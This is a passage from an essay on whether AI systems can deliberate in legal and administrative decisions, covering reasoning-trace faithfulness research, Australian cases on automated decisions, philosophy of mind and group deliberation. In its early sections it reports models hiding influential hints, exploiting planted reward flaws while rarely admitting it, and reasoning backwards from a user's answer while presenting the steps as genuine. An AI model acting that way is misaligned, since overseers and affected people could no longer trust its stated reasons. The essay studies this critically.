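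Those models had not been trained as reasoning models. In 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Yanda Chen tested two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They used six kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion and an answer hidden in the question's formatting. When a hint changed the answer, Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek 39%. For the hint that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for DeepSeek.

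A model sometimes changes its answer by chance, and the researchers corrected for this. Let p be the share of questions on which the model moves to the hinted answer, and q the share on which it moves to some other new answer. With n options, chance should account for about q / (n − 2) of the moves to the hinted one. If s is the share of those moves in which the trace mentions the hint, the corrected rate is

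s′ = s / (1 − q / ((n − 2)p))

Suppose there are four options, p is 30% and q is 6%. Chance then accounts for 3 of p's 30 percentage points, so a raw rate of 25% becomes about 28%.

Unfaithful traces, which omitted the hint, were longer on average than those that mentioned it. The models were also less faithful on harder questions. Further training that rewarded right answers improved faithfulness at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

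In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model in environments with a planted flaw that let it earn rewards for wrong answers. It learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six environments, its reasoning traces mentioned the flaw less than 2% of the time.

Without planted hints, detectable failures are much rarer. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether the second is longer than the first. A model that answers yes to both has contradicted itself, and if it does so consistently and argues for each answer, at least one argument is probably a rationalisation. They found this pattern in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. The test catches only rationalisations that produce a contradiction,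 so the true rates may be higher.

Developers have since replaced all of these models, and the exact rates may not apply to the ones a court would use today, but the problem remains. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) review the research in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* and describe reasoning traces as at best a partial and unreliable record of what produced the answer. They report that larger models can be less faithful than smaller ones, and they expect faithfulness to depend largely on training. The traces that Esakkiraja and colleagues collected are further evidence of this unreliability, since they often argued for a choice the researchers had induced.

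The hint test is stricter than American law in one respect, because a trace fails if it omits a reason that made a difference, even if the reasons it contains were also real. Under the 2019 census ruling, an agency may leave some of its reasons unstated. To show that a model's explanation was a pretext in the Court's sense, a challenger would need evidence that the stated reasons had little or no influence. The experiments that removed or corrupted traces come closer to testing for that influence, and their results were mixed.

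### When the model needs the written steps

The hints in these experiments are so easy to use that a model has little need to mention them. A model that reads "the answer is C" can act on it without writing anything down. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested whether this explains the low rates at which models mention the hints.

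METR's researchers replaced the simple hints with clues that a model had to work to decode, for example by doing a calculation. They also checked whether the model could use each clue without writing out its reasoning. When it could not, its trace almost always showed it working through the clue. The model needed the text as working memory, much as most people need paper for long division, so the steps that produced its answer had to appear there.

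This is useful for some legal work. A model probably cannot calculate a pension from 30 years of irregular contributions without writing down the intermediate figures, which a reviewer can check. If they show that the model used the wrong year's rate, that mistake very likely caused the error in the final amount.

The nurse's case is less reassuring because a model can decide it without writing out any reasoning first. It can read the file and produce "revoke" as its first word. It can judge whether a witness sounds honest or a sentence seems too harsh in the same way. Institutions most want deliberation on these questions, yet an irrelevant detail could sway the model's answer without leaving any sign in the trace.

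Even when the steps are necessary, a faithful trace may not explain why the model took them. A trace could include every figure in the pension calculation without showing why the model chose one method when the law allowed two.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can check a model's stated reasons against its internal activity. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the sum, and another calculated its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

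Claude's description of how it added the numbers gave a correct method, but not the one it had used. Claude learned to do sums from one set of training examples and to explain them from another, and nothing forced its explanations to match its methods. Nisbett and Wilson's subjects similarly explained their choices with a theory about how people usually choose.

A second example is closer to what courts worry about. The researchers asked the model for a calculation involving the cosine of a large number, which it could not compute internally, and told it that the user had got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, and the model reported a cosine of 0.8, which gives exactly 4. The researchers traced the model's internal activity and found that it had worked backwards from the user's answer to get 0.8. On an easier problem involving the square root of 0.64, they found that the model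 did compute the step it wrote down.

Both pieces of working look equally honest on the page. A nursing board could similarly decide to revoke a nurse's license and then rate the risk to patients high enough to require it.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey also tested whether models can report on their own internal activity. He inserted the pattern of activity for a concept into a model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, but it detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time.

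One of Lindsey's experiments closely resembles choice blindness. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called the word a mistake. When he repeated the test after inserting the concept of bread into the model's activity from before the answer, the model tended to accept the word as its own and make up a reason for it. In one way this is better than what people did with the photographs, since the model was at least using some record of its earlier activity. But the record was false, and that didn't make the explanation any less fluent.

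These methods are still far from usable in court. In the *Biology* study, Lindsey and colleagues reported that their tracing method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, it captured only a fraction of the computation, and a researcher could need hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words. A licensing file may run to hundreds of pages. Simpler tools, such as the probes that Boppana and colleagues used to detect a model's answer before it appeared in the text, can handle longer material. They can show that the model reached "revoke" early, but not which facts led to that answer.

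Researchers have become less ambitious about explaining models completely. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, described his team's change of direction in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that Anthropic's team will now favour safety work that can prove useful within 18 months. Tools that translate internal activity into ordinary text have worked better, and Anthropic already uses them in some of its model monitoring. But the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

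A translation of this kind would be tempting evidence in court because a judge could read it like a witness statement. But it would need the same scrutiny as a trace, since it also comes from a trained system and can be plausible without being accurate.

*Morgan* would be a poor reason to refuse such evidence. Frankfurter was protecting the independence of officials and judges, and nobody threatens a model's independence by asking it questions or inspecting its activity. The better objection is that the model's answers may be unreliable. If the nurse's lawyer asked the board's model why it chose revocation, it might give a clear, sincere-sounding answer that was no more accurate than its account of how it added 36 and 59.

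The lawyer would learn more by changing the file. Suppose the model's stated reason is a missed drug test. The lawyer could have the board delete that line and rerun the model many times. If the output is now usually "retain", the missed test mattered. If the output is "revoke" just as often as before, but now cites the patients' letters, the stated reason probably didn't decide the case. It might still have been one of several reasons that were each strong enough alone, so the lawyer would need to have the others deleted too, first one at a time and then together.

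## Whether a decision needs a mind behind it

Suppose the lawyer's reruns show that the model's output changes when the missed drug test is removed from the board's file, and that the model's stated reasons are the ones that made the difference. Some lawyers and philosophers would still deny that the model had decided anything, because they think only a mind can decide. An Australian court came close to adopting that view in a dispute over a tax bill.

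### A letter nobody had read

Joseph Pintarich filed four years of tax returns late. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office billed him $1,156,787.72, about $821,000 of it in tax and $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest, and that request led to the Federal Court of Australia's decision in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018).

Ian Celantano, an official in Hobart, discussed the request with Pintarich by phone. Pintarich remembered hearing that if he paid by February "it will all be over and done with", and he asked for this in writing to show his bank. According to Celantano's note, the office wanted the tax in full while it considered the interest. Celantano then typed some details into a template, and a computer produced a letter agreeing to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 as a "payout figure" that included estimated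 interest. Celantano never read the letter, but the bank relied on it to lend Pintarich the money, and he paid on time.

The office later demanded about $345,000 in interest, and in 2016 agreed to cancel only part of it. Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power to cancel the interest when it sent the letter, and could not use that power again.

All three judges thought the natural reading of the letter was that the payment would settle the whole debt, but Pintarich lost two to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to cancel interest requires "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an "objective manifestation" of that conclusion. The letter looked like the outward expression of a decision, but Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. He wrongly believed he lacked the authority to cancel such a large sum.

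Pintarich had no decision to rely on. This is a different fault from the one in *Carrascalao*, where the minister did make decisions, but the court set them aside because he had reached them too quickly.

The majority took their two requirements from a refugee case in which a tribunal member had certainly made up his mind, but the parties disputed when his decision became final. They accepted that the requirements might not suit every context. In another case, a council gave one organisation a permit for beach polo and so implicitly refused a rival that wanted the same beach on the same day, even if nobody had considered the refusal. The majority also conceded that Pintarich's treatment might seem unfair and that people might trust official letters less, but they expected such mix-ups to be rare.

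Justice Kerr, dissenting, would have asked whether Celantano was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would see the result as a decision. Celantano had the authority, was doing his job and meant to send a letter. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter, signs it without checking it and misses the typist's mistake. A court order also counts as a decision even if it fails to express what the judge intended. Kerr doubted that such cases would stay rare, since several departments already relied on automated systems for bulk decisions, and he wrote that the legal conception of a decision "cannot be static".

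Kerr's approach is fairer to people who receive official letters, because they have no way to check what an official was thinking. The majority's rule lets an agency disown a letter by proving that nobody had thought about it. The rule could also work against an agency, because a nurse who received a computer-written revocation that nobody had read could argue that the board had never revoked the licence. *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (Huggins, 2018) reports that the High Court refused to hear an appeal, so the majority's ruling stood.

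*Pintarich* is weaker authority against AI than it may seem. The template had not assessed anything, so the judges did not have to consider whether a system that evaluated the arguments could supply the "mental process" they required.

### When a statute fills the gap

Parliament can get around the problem by passing a law. Kerr cited section 66 of the Business Names Registration Act 2011, which allows a computer program's decisions to count as those of a government agency. Lawyers call this deeming, meaning the law treats something as true whether or not it is. Under a similar statute, a program could revoke the nurse's licence and the law would treat the chair as having made the decision, even if the chair took no part in it.

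Such provisions have become more common. Huggins cites a 2017 count of 29 in federal legislation, and *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026) puts the number at 46 as of 2024. Under the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), a system that makes decisions under legislation needs express authority from Parliament. The law must also nominate someone with ultimate responsibility, usually a minister or the head of an agency, who is "taken" to have made the decision. The express authority requirement applies to systems that make decisions, so agencies have some incentive to describe their software as merely advisory.

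Little is lost if a computer checks whether somebody's name is on a register, but a 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for Australians with permanent and significant disabilities, went much further. As introduced in May, it let the scheme's chief executive use computer programs for actions that involve exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgment or forming "a state of mind".

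Brennan and colleagues, from the University of Technology Sydney, knew of no other Australian law that expressly allowed automated systems to make discretionary decisions. They recommended that people generally keep making such decisions, except where automation clearly benefited the person affected. Parliament had passed the bill by late August, according to the scheme's website (NDIS, 2026). The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists the Senate's amendments, none of which concerns automation.

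A law like this can work even if the program has no state of mind. In principle, Parliament could deem the toss of a coin to be a minister's decision. Deeming statutes therefore show that the law can do without a mental process, but not that a computer has one. They also leave courts with the awkward question of how someone who is only deemed to have decided could "read, identify, understand and evaluate" anyone's arguments.

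Broader reform has been slow. In July 2023 the royal commission into Robodebt, an unlawful scheme that used automation to pursue welfare recipients for debts, recommended a legal framework for automated decisions. A consultation on reform ended in January 2025 (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025), but the government announced only in July 2026 that the Attorney-General would lead work on a framework (Pollock, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*, 2026). From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must disclose their use of automated decisions in their privacy policies (Corrs, *Automated decision-making*).

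People can take part in a decision without being able to change it, as happened with an aged-care tool. From November 2025, assessors had to enter information about older people into the tool, which then set their level of funding. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that some people whose health had declined were classified for less support, and that the assessors could not override the result. The government later allowed a correction, but only for cases that are "clearly incorrect", according to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). Chaney's private member's bill, introduced in September, would require human oversight and a power to override the system in all high-risk government decisions.

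### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Philosophers have tried to define the mental process that reasoning requires. In *What Is Inference?* (2014), Paul Boghossian proposes the "taking condition". Suppose a board member believes that the nurse completed treatment and that nurses who complete treatment rarely steal again, and concludes that this nurse probably won't. Under the taking condition, this is an inference only if the member takes the two beliefs to support the conclusion and draws the conclusion for that reason.

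The condition excludes cases where one thought merely causes another. Boghossian describes a depressive who thinks "I am having so much fun" and then finds himself thinking about how much suffering there is in the world. He doesn't regard his fun as evidence of suffering, so he hasn't inferred anything. Critics could say the same of a language model. The words about treatment make the words about low risk more probable, but perhaps nothing in the model takes the treatment to *support* that conclusion. If so, the model can't deliberate, since weighing reasons involves drawing conclusions from them.

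It is hard to explain what "taking" is. The obvious answer, that it is another belief that the premises support the conclusion, leads to a regress that goes back to an 1895 dialogue by Lewis Carroll. The Tortoise accepts two premises about a triangle but not the conclusion that follows from them. Achilles persuades him to accept that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise writes this down as a third premise but still won't accept the conclusion, so Achilles has to ask him to accept a fourth, and so on forever.

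The taking condition has the same problem if taking is a belief that serves as an extra premise. Let P be the premises and C the conclusion:

- To infer C from P, a thinker needs the belief T₁, that P supports C.
- To infer C from P and T₁, a thinker needs the belief T₂, that P and T₁ together support C.

The list never ends, so nobody could ever complete an inference.

Boghossian suggests that to take the premises to support the conclusion is to follow a rule of inference, and that rule-following may be too basic to explain in other terms. This avoids the extra premise, but applying a general rule to a particular case looks like an inference itself, a problem Boghossian had raised in earlier work. His suggestion is also little help with machines, because it provides no way to tell whether a machine is following a rule or only behaving as if it were.

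Other philosophers, including Markos Valaris, treat taking the premises to support the conclusion as part of drawing it, so there is no earlier step to justify. John Broome explains rule-following partly through dispositions, such as a readiness to correct a conclusion that no longer seems right after checking. Crispin Wright, Conor McHugh and Jonathan Way reject the taking condition. One reason to reject it is that young children seem to reason before they have any concept of one claim supporting another.

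Broome's account is the most useful for judging machines, because researchers can look for the dispositions it describes. DeepSeek-R1 did something like correcting itself when it identified a question as about Python 3 and dropped its Python 2 answer, though it is much less clear that anything "seemed right" to it. Because of the regress, people must also at some point move from premises to a conclusion without a further belief that licenses the move, so lacking such a belief can't disqualify a machine.

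### Symbols and meaning

The philosopher John Searle made a more sweeping argument in 1980, which Avery applies to law. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a sealed room with an English rulebook. Slips of Chinese writing come in, and the person uses the rulebook to choose which characters to send back. To people outside, the replies look like a native speaker's, but the person inside understands none of them. Searle concludes that manipulating symbols by formal rules is not enough to understand what they mean. A language model converts the nurse's file into numbered tokens and computes more tokens from them. On Searle's view, it understands "theft" no better than the person in the room understands the Chinese word for it.

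A common reply is that the person is only one part of a system, and the system as a whole may understand Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and leave the room, and would still understand nothing. His critics replied that the memorised system might understand Chinese even if the person carrying it out did not. They also pointed out that no individual neuron understands English. Searle thought that brains have causal powers that programs lack, and noted that a computer simulation of digestion doesn't digest anything.

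The central question is whether understanding depends on how a system is organised or on what it is made of. Searle's Chinese room story makes organisation seem insufficient, but that intuition is weak evidence. A rulebook good enough to produce convincing replies would be enormous, and one person might need many lifetimes to write a single reply. Our intuitions about people leafing through books may not apply to a system like that.

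### The "hard problem" of machine-made law

Avery borrows the phrase "hard problem" from the philosopher David Chalmers, who used it for the problem of explaining conscious experience. Bias, error and secrecy are "easy" problems because we can imagine a solution, even if we never achieve one. The hard problem is whether an AI's judgment would be law in the full sense even if it were identical to a human judge's.

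Some of the arguments Avery collects treat law as something people do together. Aristotle thought a good citizen must know both how to rule and how to be ruled. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that legal norms depend on whether everyone they affect could agree to them in rational discussion. Avery imagines a woman contesting a fine in a small-claims court. A machine might apply the rules to her statement perfectly, but the hearing was supposed to give her a person who would listen, weigh her arguments and take responsibility for the decision.

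Responsibility is separate from deliberation, since someone can answer for a decision without having weighed anything. Avery also suggests that automated systems can state a conclusion but can't take part in the practice of explaining how officials weighed competing claims. That describes a program that issues parking fines well, but a language model can write such an explanation at length, and the harder question is whether the explanation is true.

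Other arguments concern what Avery calls a first-person deficit. The legal scholar Joshua Davis argues that moral judgment requires a conscious being who can evaluate reasons, endorse them and live by them. This matters most in what H.L.A. Hart called "penumbral" cases, where the rules don't settle the answer and a judge has to use discretion. On this view, a machine has no standpoint from which to make such a choice. Avery adds that a machine cannot bear responsibility, receive blame or praise, or "be persuaded by counterargument". Persuasion does not belong on that list, because models change their answers in response to arguments, both good and bad, and researchers can measure how often.

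Avery examines how people respond to law, recognising that simply defining it as a human practice would be circular. In an experiment, participants considered a court's opinion about the use of a public park. The court either worked alone, used AI for research, or approved an opinion that AI had researched and drafted. The text was identical in all three versions. Participants gave significantly less moral authority to the AI-drafted opinion than to the human one, and somewhat less to the opinion for which the court used AI only for research. Avery acknowledges that such studies are few and their samples modest.

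The experiment shows that people care who wrote a judgment, but not that they are right to care. Legal positivists, who think a law's validity depends on its official source, could accept an AI judgment as law if the proper authority had approved the procedure. Deeming statutes rely on the same idea. Avery replies that this idea explains why a judgment is valid, but not how the law earns people's respect.

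### The functionalist reply

Functionalists define mental states by what they do. The belief that the nurse has recovered is a state that evidence such as the rehabilitation report tends to produce and a failed drug test tends to remove. Combined with other beliefs and aims, this belief makes a vote to retain the licence more likely. On this view, anything with states that play these roles has beliefs, whether it is made of neurons or computer chips. Functionalists can explain the taking condition similarly. A system takes the report to support its conclusion if, for example, doubts about the report weaken the conclusion and similar reports have similar effects in other cases.

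Functionalists do not have to accept good behaviour as proof of a mind. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up each reply in a gigantic stored list. Nothing inside it would play the role of a belief. A functionalist therefore needs to know how a model gets from the case file to its answer, and the evidence from inside models is mixed. Claude 3.5 Haiku did compute a square root it wrote down, but on a harder problem it worked backwards from the answer the user had suggested.

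The main objection to functionalism is that a system might have states with all the right causes and effects and still experience nothing. One response is that weighing reasons requires beliefs but not experiences. Davis would disagree, at least about moral judgment. The disagreement matters in the nurse's case because a decider that has never had anything to lose may be able to list the effects of losing a livelihood without grasping why they are bad.

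Daniel Dennett questioned whether consciousness is what we think it is. As Avery summarises his view, it may be an illusion that the brain's processing creates, in which case a machine's lack of it may matter less. Avery answers that people at least live inside the illusion, treating reasons as their own and accepting blame, whereas AI systems do not profess to do so. That is weak evidence, because what a model professes depends heavily on its training. A developer could train a model to say it accepts blame, and that would not show whether it had a mind.

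### Boards have no single mind

Companies, courts and licensing boards make decisions, though none of them has a mind like Celantano's. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that such groups can still be agents. On their account, an agent needs some representation of how things are, some goals, and the ability to act on both. One of their first examples is a small robot that sets fallen cylinders upright.

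It may seem that a board's views are just those of its members, but voting can pull the two apart. Imagine that the nursing board must revoke a licence if it makes all three of certain findings, and must not revoke it otherwise. Its three members disagree as follows:

| | Serious misconduct? | Likely to relapse? | Too risky even under supervision? | Revoke? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
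| Member B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member rejects one finding and therefore opposes revocation, yet every finding has a majority. If the board votes on the findings and applies the law to the results, it will revoke the licence even though every member opposes this. If it votes only on the outcome, the nurse will keep the licence even though the three majority findings together require revocation. List and Pettit call this kind of conflict the discursive dilemma. They proved in 2002 that no method can always give complete and consistent answers to connected questions like these if it counts members equally and settles every question in the same way from the votes on that question alone.

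If the board revokes the licence on the basis of its findings, no member has inferred that the board should revoke it. Either the board made that inference without having a mind of its own, or a group can reach a reasoned decision without anyone making the inference.

Sceptics about AI can fairly reply that people who knew what theft and relapse are made each of the board's findings, and that a language model has no such people inside it. But requiring minds somewhere in the process is weaker than requiring a conscious decider, as Davis does. List himself has argued that groups probably have no consciousness of their own. The weaker requirement also doesn't guarantee deliberation. The aged-care tool met it, since human assessors gathered the information, but they could not change the result.

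### Which versions evidence could settle

The narrowest version of the requirement is that a particular official reached a conclusion, and evidence can settle whether that happened. In *Pintarich*, Celantano's testimony and later conduct were enough. Surveys can also establish whether people respect AI-written judgments less, and whether the difference shrinks as people get used to such judgments. Courts and legislatures must choose whether the law should require an official to reach a conclusion.

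The functionalist version can be tested against evidence too, though nobody has enough yet. Researchers can change the reasons in a case, observe the effect on a model's answer and trace some of the steps in between. But they would first have to agree on how closely a model's internal state must match the role of a belief to count as one, and no experiment can decide that.

No test of performance could refute Searle's Chinese room argument, because he assumed that the room's answers were perfect. A full account of how a model works would not refute it either, since he also assumed that we know exactly what happens in the room.

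Consciousness is a slightly more hopeful case because scientists have competing theories of which processes produce it, and support for one of them could make machine consciousness seem more or less likely. But they test these theories largely on people, who can report what they experience. A model trained on human writing could produce the same reports whether or not it experienced anything.

If the nurse argued in court that the board's model was not conscious, neither side could prove its case. The nurse would do better to ask whether any board member had reached a conclusion before the letter went out. If the system's log shows that nobody opened the draft, the nurse has an argument a court already knows how to assess.

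## Deliberating with other people

Suppose all three members of the nursing board read the file, reach honest conclusions at home and email their votes to the clerk. The clerk counts two for revocation and writes to the nurse. The objection in *Pintarich* would fail here, because each member made up their mind. But the members never spoke to one another, and the law often requires a group to confer before it decides.

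### Why counting votes is not enough

American courts object to verdicts that jurors reach by lot and to quotient verdicts, in which jurors agree in advance to award the average of the sums they each write down for damages. Averaging is a decent way to estimate an unknown quantity, since individual errors partly cancel out. Courts object to the advance agreement because it means no juror has to defend a figure or listen to anyone else defend theirs. If the jurors work out the average first, then discuss it and agree on it, the verdict normally stands.

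The rule against averaging jurors' figures is hard to enforce. In *McDonald v. Pless* (1915), the losing side wanted a juror to testify that the jury had set its award of $2,916 that way. The Supreme Court did not allow the testimony, partly so that jurors could speak frankly in private.

Similarly, under federal criminal procedure, if a juror falls ill during deliberations and an alternate takes over, the judge must tell the jury to restart its deliberations from the beginning. Starting over would be pointless if only the votes mattered, because the other eleven jurors could keep theirs and ask the alternate for one.

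Appeal judges must also stay open to one another's arguments until the end. In 2018 a federal appeals court issued a decision 11 days after the death of Stephen Reinhardt, the judge who wrote it. Only five of the ten surviving judges supported his opinion, so it lacked a majority without his vote. The Supreme Court held in *Yovino v. Rizo* (2019) that his vote could not count, because judges may change their minds until the court releases its decision.

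Discussion may change fewer results than these rules suggest. For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel reconstructed the first ballots in 225 trials and found that the initial majority won about nine times in ten. Discussion can also push a group to extremes. In an experiment by David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman (2000), 27% of about 500 mock juries awarded punitive damages at least as high as their harshest member had wanted beforehand.

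### The rules for research ethics boards

Research ethics boards have unusually explicit rules about conferring. In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) must approve most federally funded research on people before it begins. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) requires each board to have at least five members with varying backgrounds, including someone whose main concerns are scientific, someone whose main concerns are nonscientific, and someone with no other connection to the institution. A member with a conflict of interest may only answer the board's questions. The board may invite outside experts, but they cannot vote.

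The board must review research at a meeting, except for some low-risk studies and minor changes. More than half the members must attend, including a nonscientist, and more than half of those present must vote for a study to approve it. Under 2017 guidance from HHS and the Food and Drug Administration, members cannot vote by email beforehand or send a substitute from their office. Absent members may send their opinions, which the others can consider but not count as votes.

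On a board of 15, eight members can hold a meeting and five of them can approve a study. The study passes even if the other three vote against it and all seven absent members have written to oppose it, which means ten of the 15 are against it. A rule for adding up opinions would not allow this. The board's rule makes more sense if its purpose is to count only people who have taken part in the discussion.

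Members can meet remotely. OPRR, an earlier federal research-protection office, accepted conference calls if everyone had the papers in advance and could "actively and equally participate" in the discussion. The University of Illinois' *Standards and Procedures* also requires that members be able to hear one another, so phoning them one at a time does not count as a meeting.

The minutes must summarise any disputes and how the board resolved them. HHS's examples of inadequate minutes include ones that record a vote only as "passed unanimously". For low-risk studies, the chair or an experienced member may approve the research alone, but only a full meeting can reject it. The board must then give its reasons and let the researcher respond.

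These rules can ensure that members have a chance to persuade one another. They cannot ensure that anyone listens.

### An exchange of reasons among equals

Jürgen Habermas bases his account of good discussion on what people commit themselves to when they argue. A board member who calls the nurse dangerous implies that this is true, that it is appropriate to say, and that the member sincerely believes it. The others can challenge any of these claims, and the member must then defend it. In an ideal discussion, anyone affected may join in, question any claim and make their own, and nobody uses threats or rank to stop them. The outcome then depends only on what Habermas calls the "unforced force of the better argument".

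Joshua Cohen turned this ideal into a procedure in *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989). The participants are free, in that no prior authority dictates the result. They must support their proposals with reasons the others could accept, so "I want it" is not enough. They are equal, so power and money don't affect anyone's chance to contribute. They aim for agreement but may vote if they cannot reach it. Cohen thinks such a vote still differs from a simple count of preferences, because the voters have been looking for reasons that could persuade everyone.

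The members of a nursing board could easily fail to deliberate as equals. If two junior members worked at the chair's hospital, they might speak as often as the chair and still not be the chair's equals. Critics such as Lynn Sanders and Iris Marion Young add that a preference for calm, orderly argument favours people with the education and status to argue that way. On a board with that preference, a patient who tells a story about the nurse may have less influence than an administrator who cites a policy, even if the story is better evidence.

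### Scoring a discussion

In 2003 Marco Steenbergen, André Bächtiger, Markus Spörndli and Jürg Steiner used Habermas's ideas to build the Discourse Quality Index, originally for parliamentary debates. Coders score each speech that contains a demand, meaning a proposal about what should or should not happen:

| What coders score | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0: someone interrupts the speaker | 1: the speaker can speak freely |
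| Justification | 0: no reasons | 3: at least two complete justifications |
| Content of the reasons | 0: one group's interests | 2: the common good |
| Respect for the groups affected | 0: only negative remarks | 2: explicitly positive remarks |
| Respect for others' demands | 0: no respect | 2: explicit respect |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0: ignores them | 3: acknowledges their value |
| Constructiveness | 0: sticks to a position | 2: offers a compromise |

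Suppose a board member says, "The chair is right that relapse is common. But suspension would protect patients, because the nurse couldn't work until the drug tests were clear, and it would let the ward keep an experienced nurse." The member would score 3 for justification, 3 for counterarguments and 2 for constructiveness.

The index measures how people speak, not whether they influence one another. A member who had already promised the chair a vote could give the same speech, and a language model could write many like it. The more recent Deliberative Reason Index, by Simon Niemeyer and Francesco Veri, avoids this problem because it doesn't score speeches. Participants rate a list of considerations and rank the options before and after the discussion. For every pair of participants, researchers compare the pair's level of agreement on the considerations with its level of agreement on the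 options. The score rises as the two levels get closer.

### When copies of one model debate

Developers have also had language models exchange answers with one another. In multi-agent debate, several models or several copies of one model answer a question separately, read one another's answers and answer again. After a few rounds, a program usually takes the most common answer as the group's. These groups often do better than a single model, but the improvement could come from the discussion or just from having several answers.

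*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the two explanations by counting the votes of five copies of a model before any discussion and again after two, three or five rounds. The seven tests ranged from arithmetic to medicine. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B, a single copy averaged 72.1%, a vote without discussion 76.9%, and the best form of debate 73.8%. For Llama 3.1-8B, the corresponding figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%. Voting accounted for most of the benefit, and discussion on average made the result worse.

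Their explanation treats each copy's belief as a tally of points. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each copy starts with three points for the right one and two for the wrong one. It gives the right answer with a probability of 3/5, or 60%. After each round, it adds a point to an answer for every copy that gave it, including itself. Let p be a copy's belief in the right answer, S its total points and n the number of answers it reads. If the copies it reads also have an average belief of p, its expected belief after the round is

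E[p′] = (Sp + np) / (S + n) = p

With five copies, three of the answers will be right on average, so the tally becomes six points out of ten, which is still 60%. If four copies are right in a given round, belief rises to 70%, and if only two are, it falls to 50%. This is a martingale, a process whose expected next value is always its current value, like a gambler's money in a fair game.

Voting does better because independent errors partly cancel out. If five copies each have a 60% chance of being right and answer independently, the majority is right about 68% of the time. If they instead talk until they all agree, and their average accuracy stays at 60%, the group is right only 60% of the time, no more often than a single copy. On arithmetic, discussion lowered accuracy by more than the theorem predicts. Qwen's vote was right 99% of the time without discussion, but only 67% of the time after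 three rounds in which every copy saw every answer. A single copy was right 81% of the time.

The theorem has a large gap as an account of deliberation because it leaves out the exchange of reasons that Habermas and Cohen care about. A copy only adds a point for each answer, so it would respond the same way if nobody gave any reasons. The experiments are better evidence that little persuasion took place, since the copies' average accuracy hardly changed from round to round.

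Discussion also led copies to abandon right answers. When the researchers stopped any copy that had found the right answer from changing it, accuracy on formal logic after five rounds rose from 50% to 68%. This requires already knowing the answer. A practical version, in which copies sometimes adopted the majority's answer, raised Qwen's average to about 76%, still slightly below a vote without discussion.

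Debate can do better under other assumptions. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) cites both the martingale result and a proof by Hu and colleagues that discussion can beat a majority vote under certain conditions. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that belief in the right answer tends to rise if the models report their confidence and are more confident when they are right. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), the improvement comes from training models to criticise what they read, so that each contributes its own judgment. A good board member also reports their confidence reliably and criticises what they read.

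Richardson and colleagues argue that models in debate display accountability to others without really having it. They take accountability to include having someone challenge how you see the problem. Much of their evidence comes from groups of similar models, which may have little to challenge one another about.

### When different models confer

Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, adapted a procedure from experiments with people to test groups of three small models from different developers: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Each model first answered alone and wrote a short justification. The three then talked in a simulated chat room for up to ten rounds, in messages of about seven words, and tried to agree on an answer.

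In one task, the models estimated the number of plastic discs in a jar from 14 photographs. The true counts ranged from 38 to 589. In another, they rated 100 papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. NeurIPS had chosen half of these papers for oral presentation and rejected the rest. The models also forecast 44 results at the 2026 football World Cup before the matches took place.

The main control was the average of the same three models' opening answers. The researchers measured the benefit of talking with Cohen's d, the average improvement divided by the standard deviation of the improvements. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. For two tasks, they also tested groups of three copies of one model:

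| Task | Benefit of talking, mixed groups (d) | Difference after talking, three copies of one model (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Counting discs | 0.40 | 0.06 to 0.14, no clear effect |
| Rating papers | 0.25 | 0.01 to 0.10, no clear effect |
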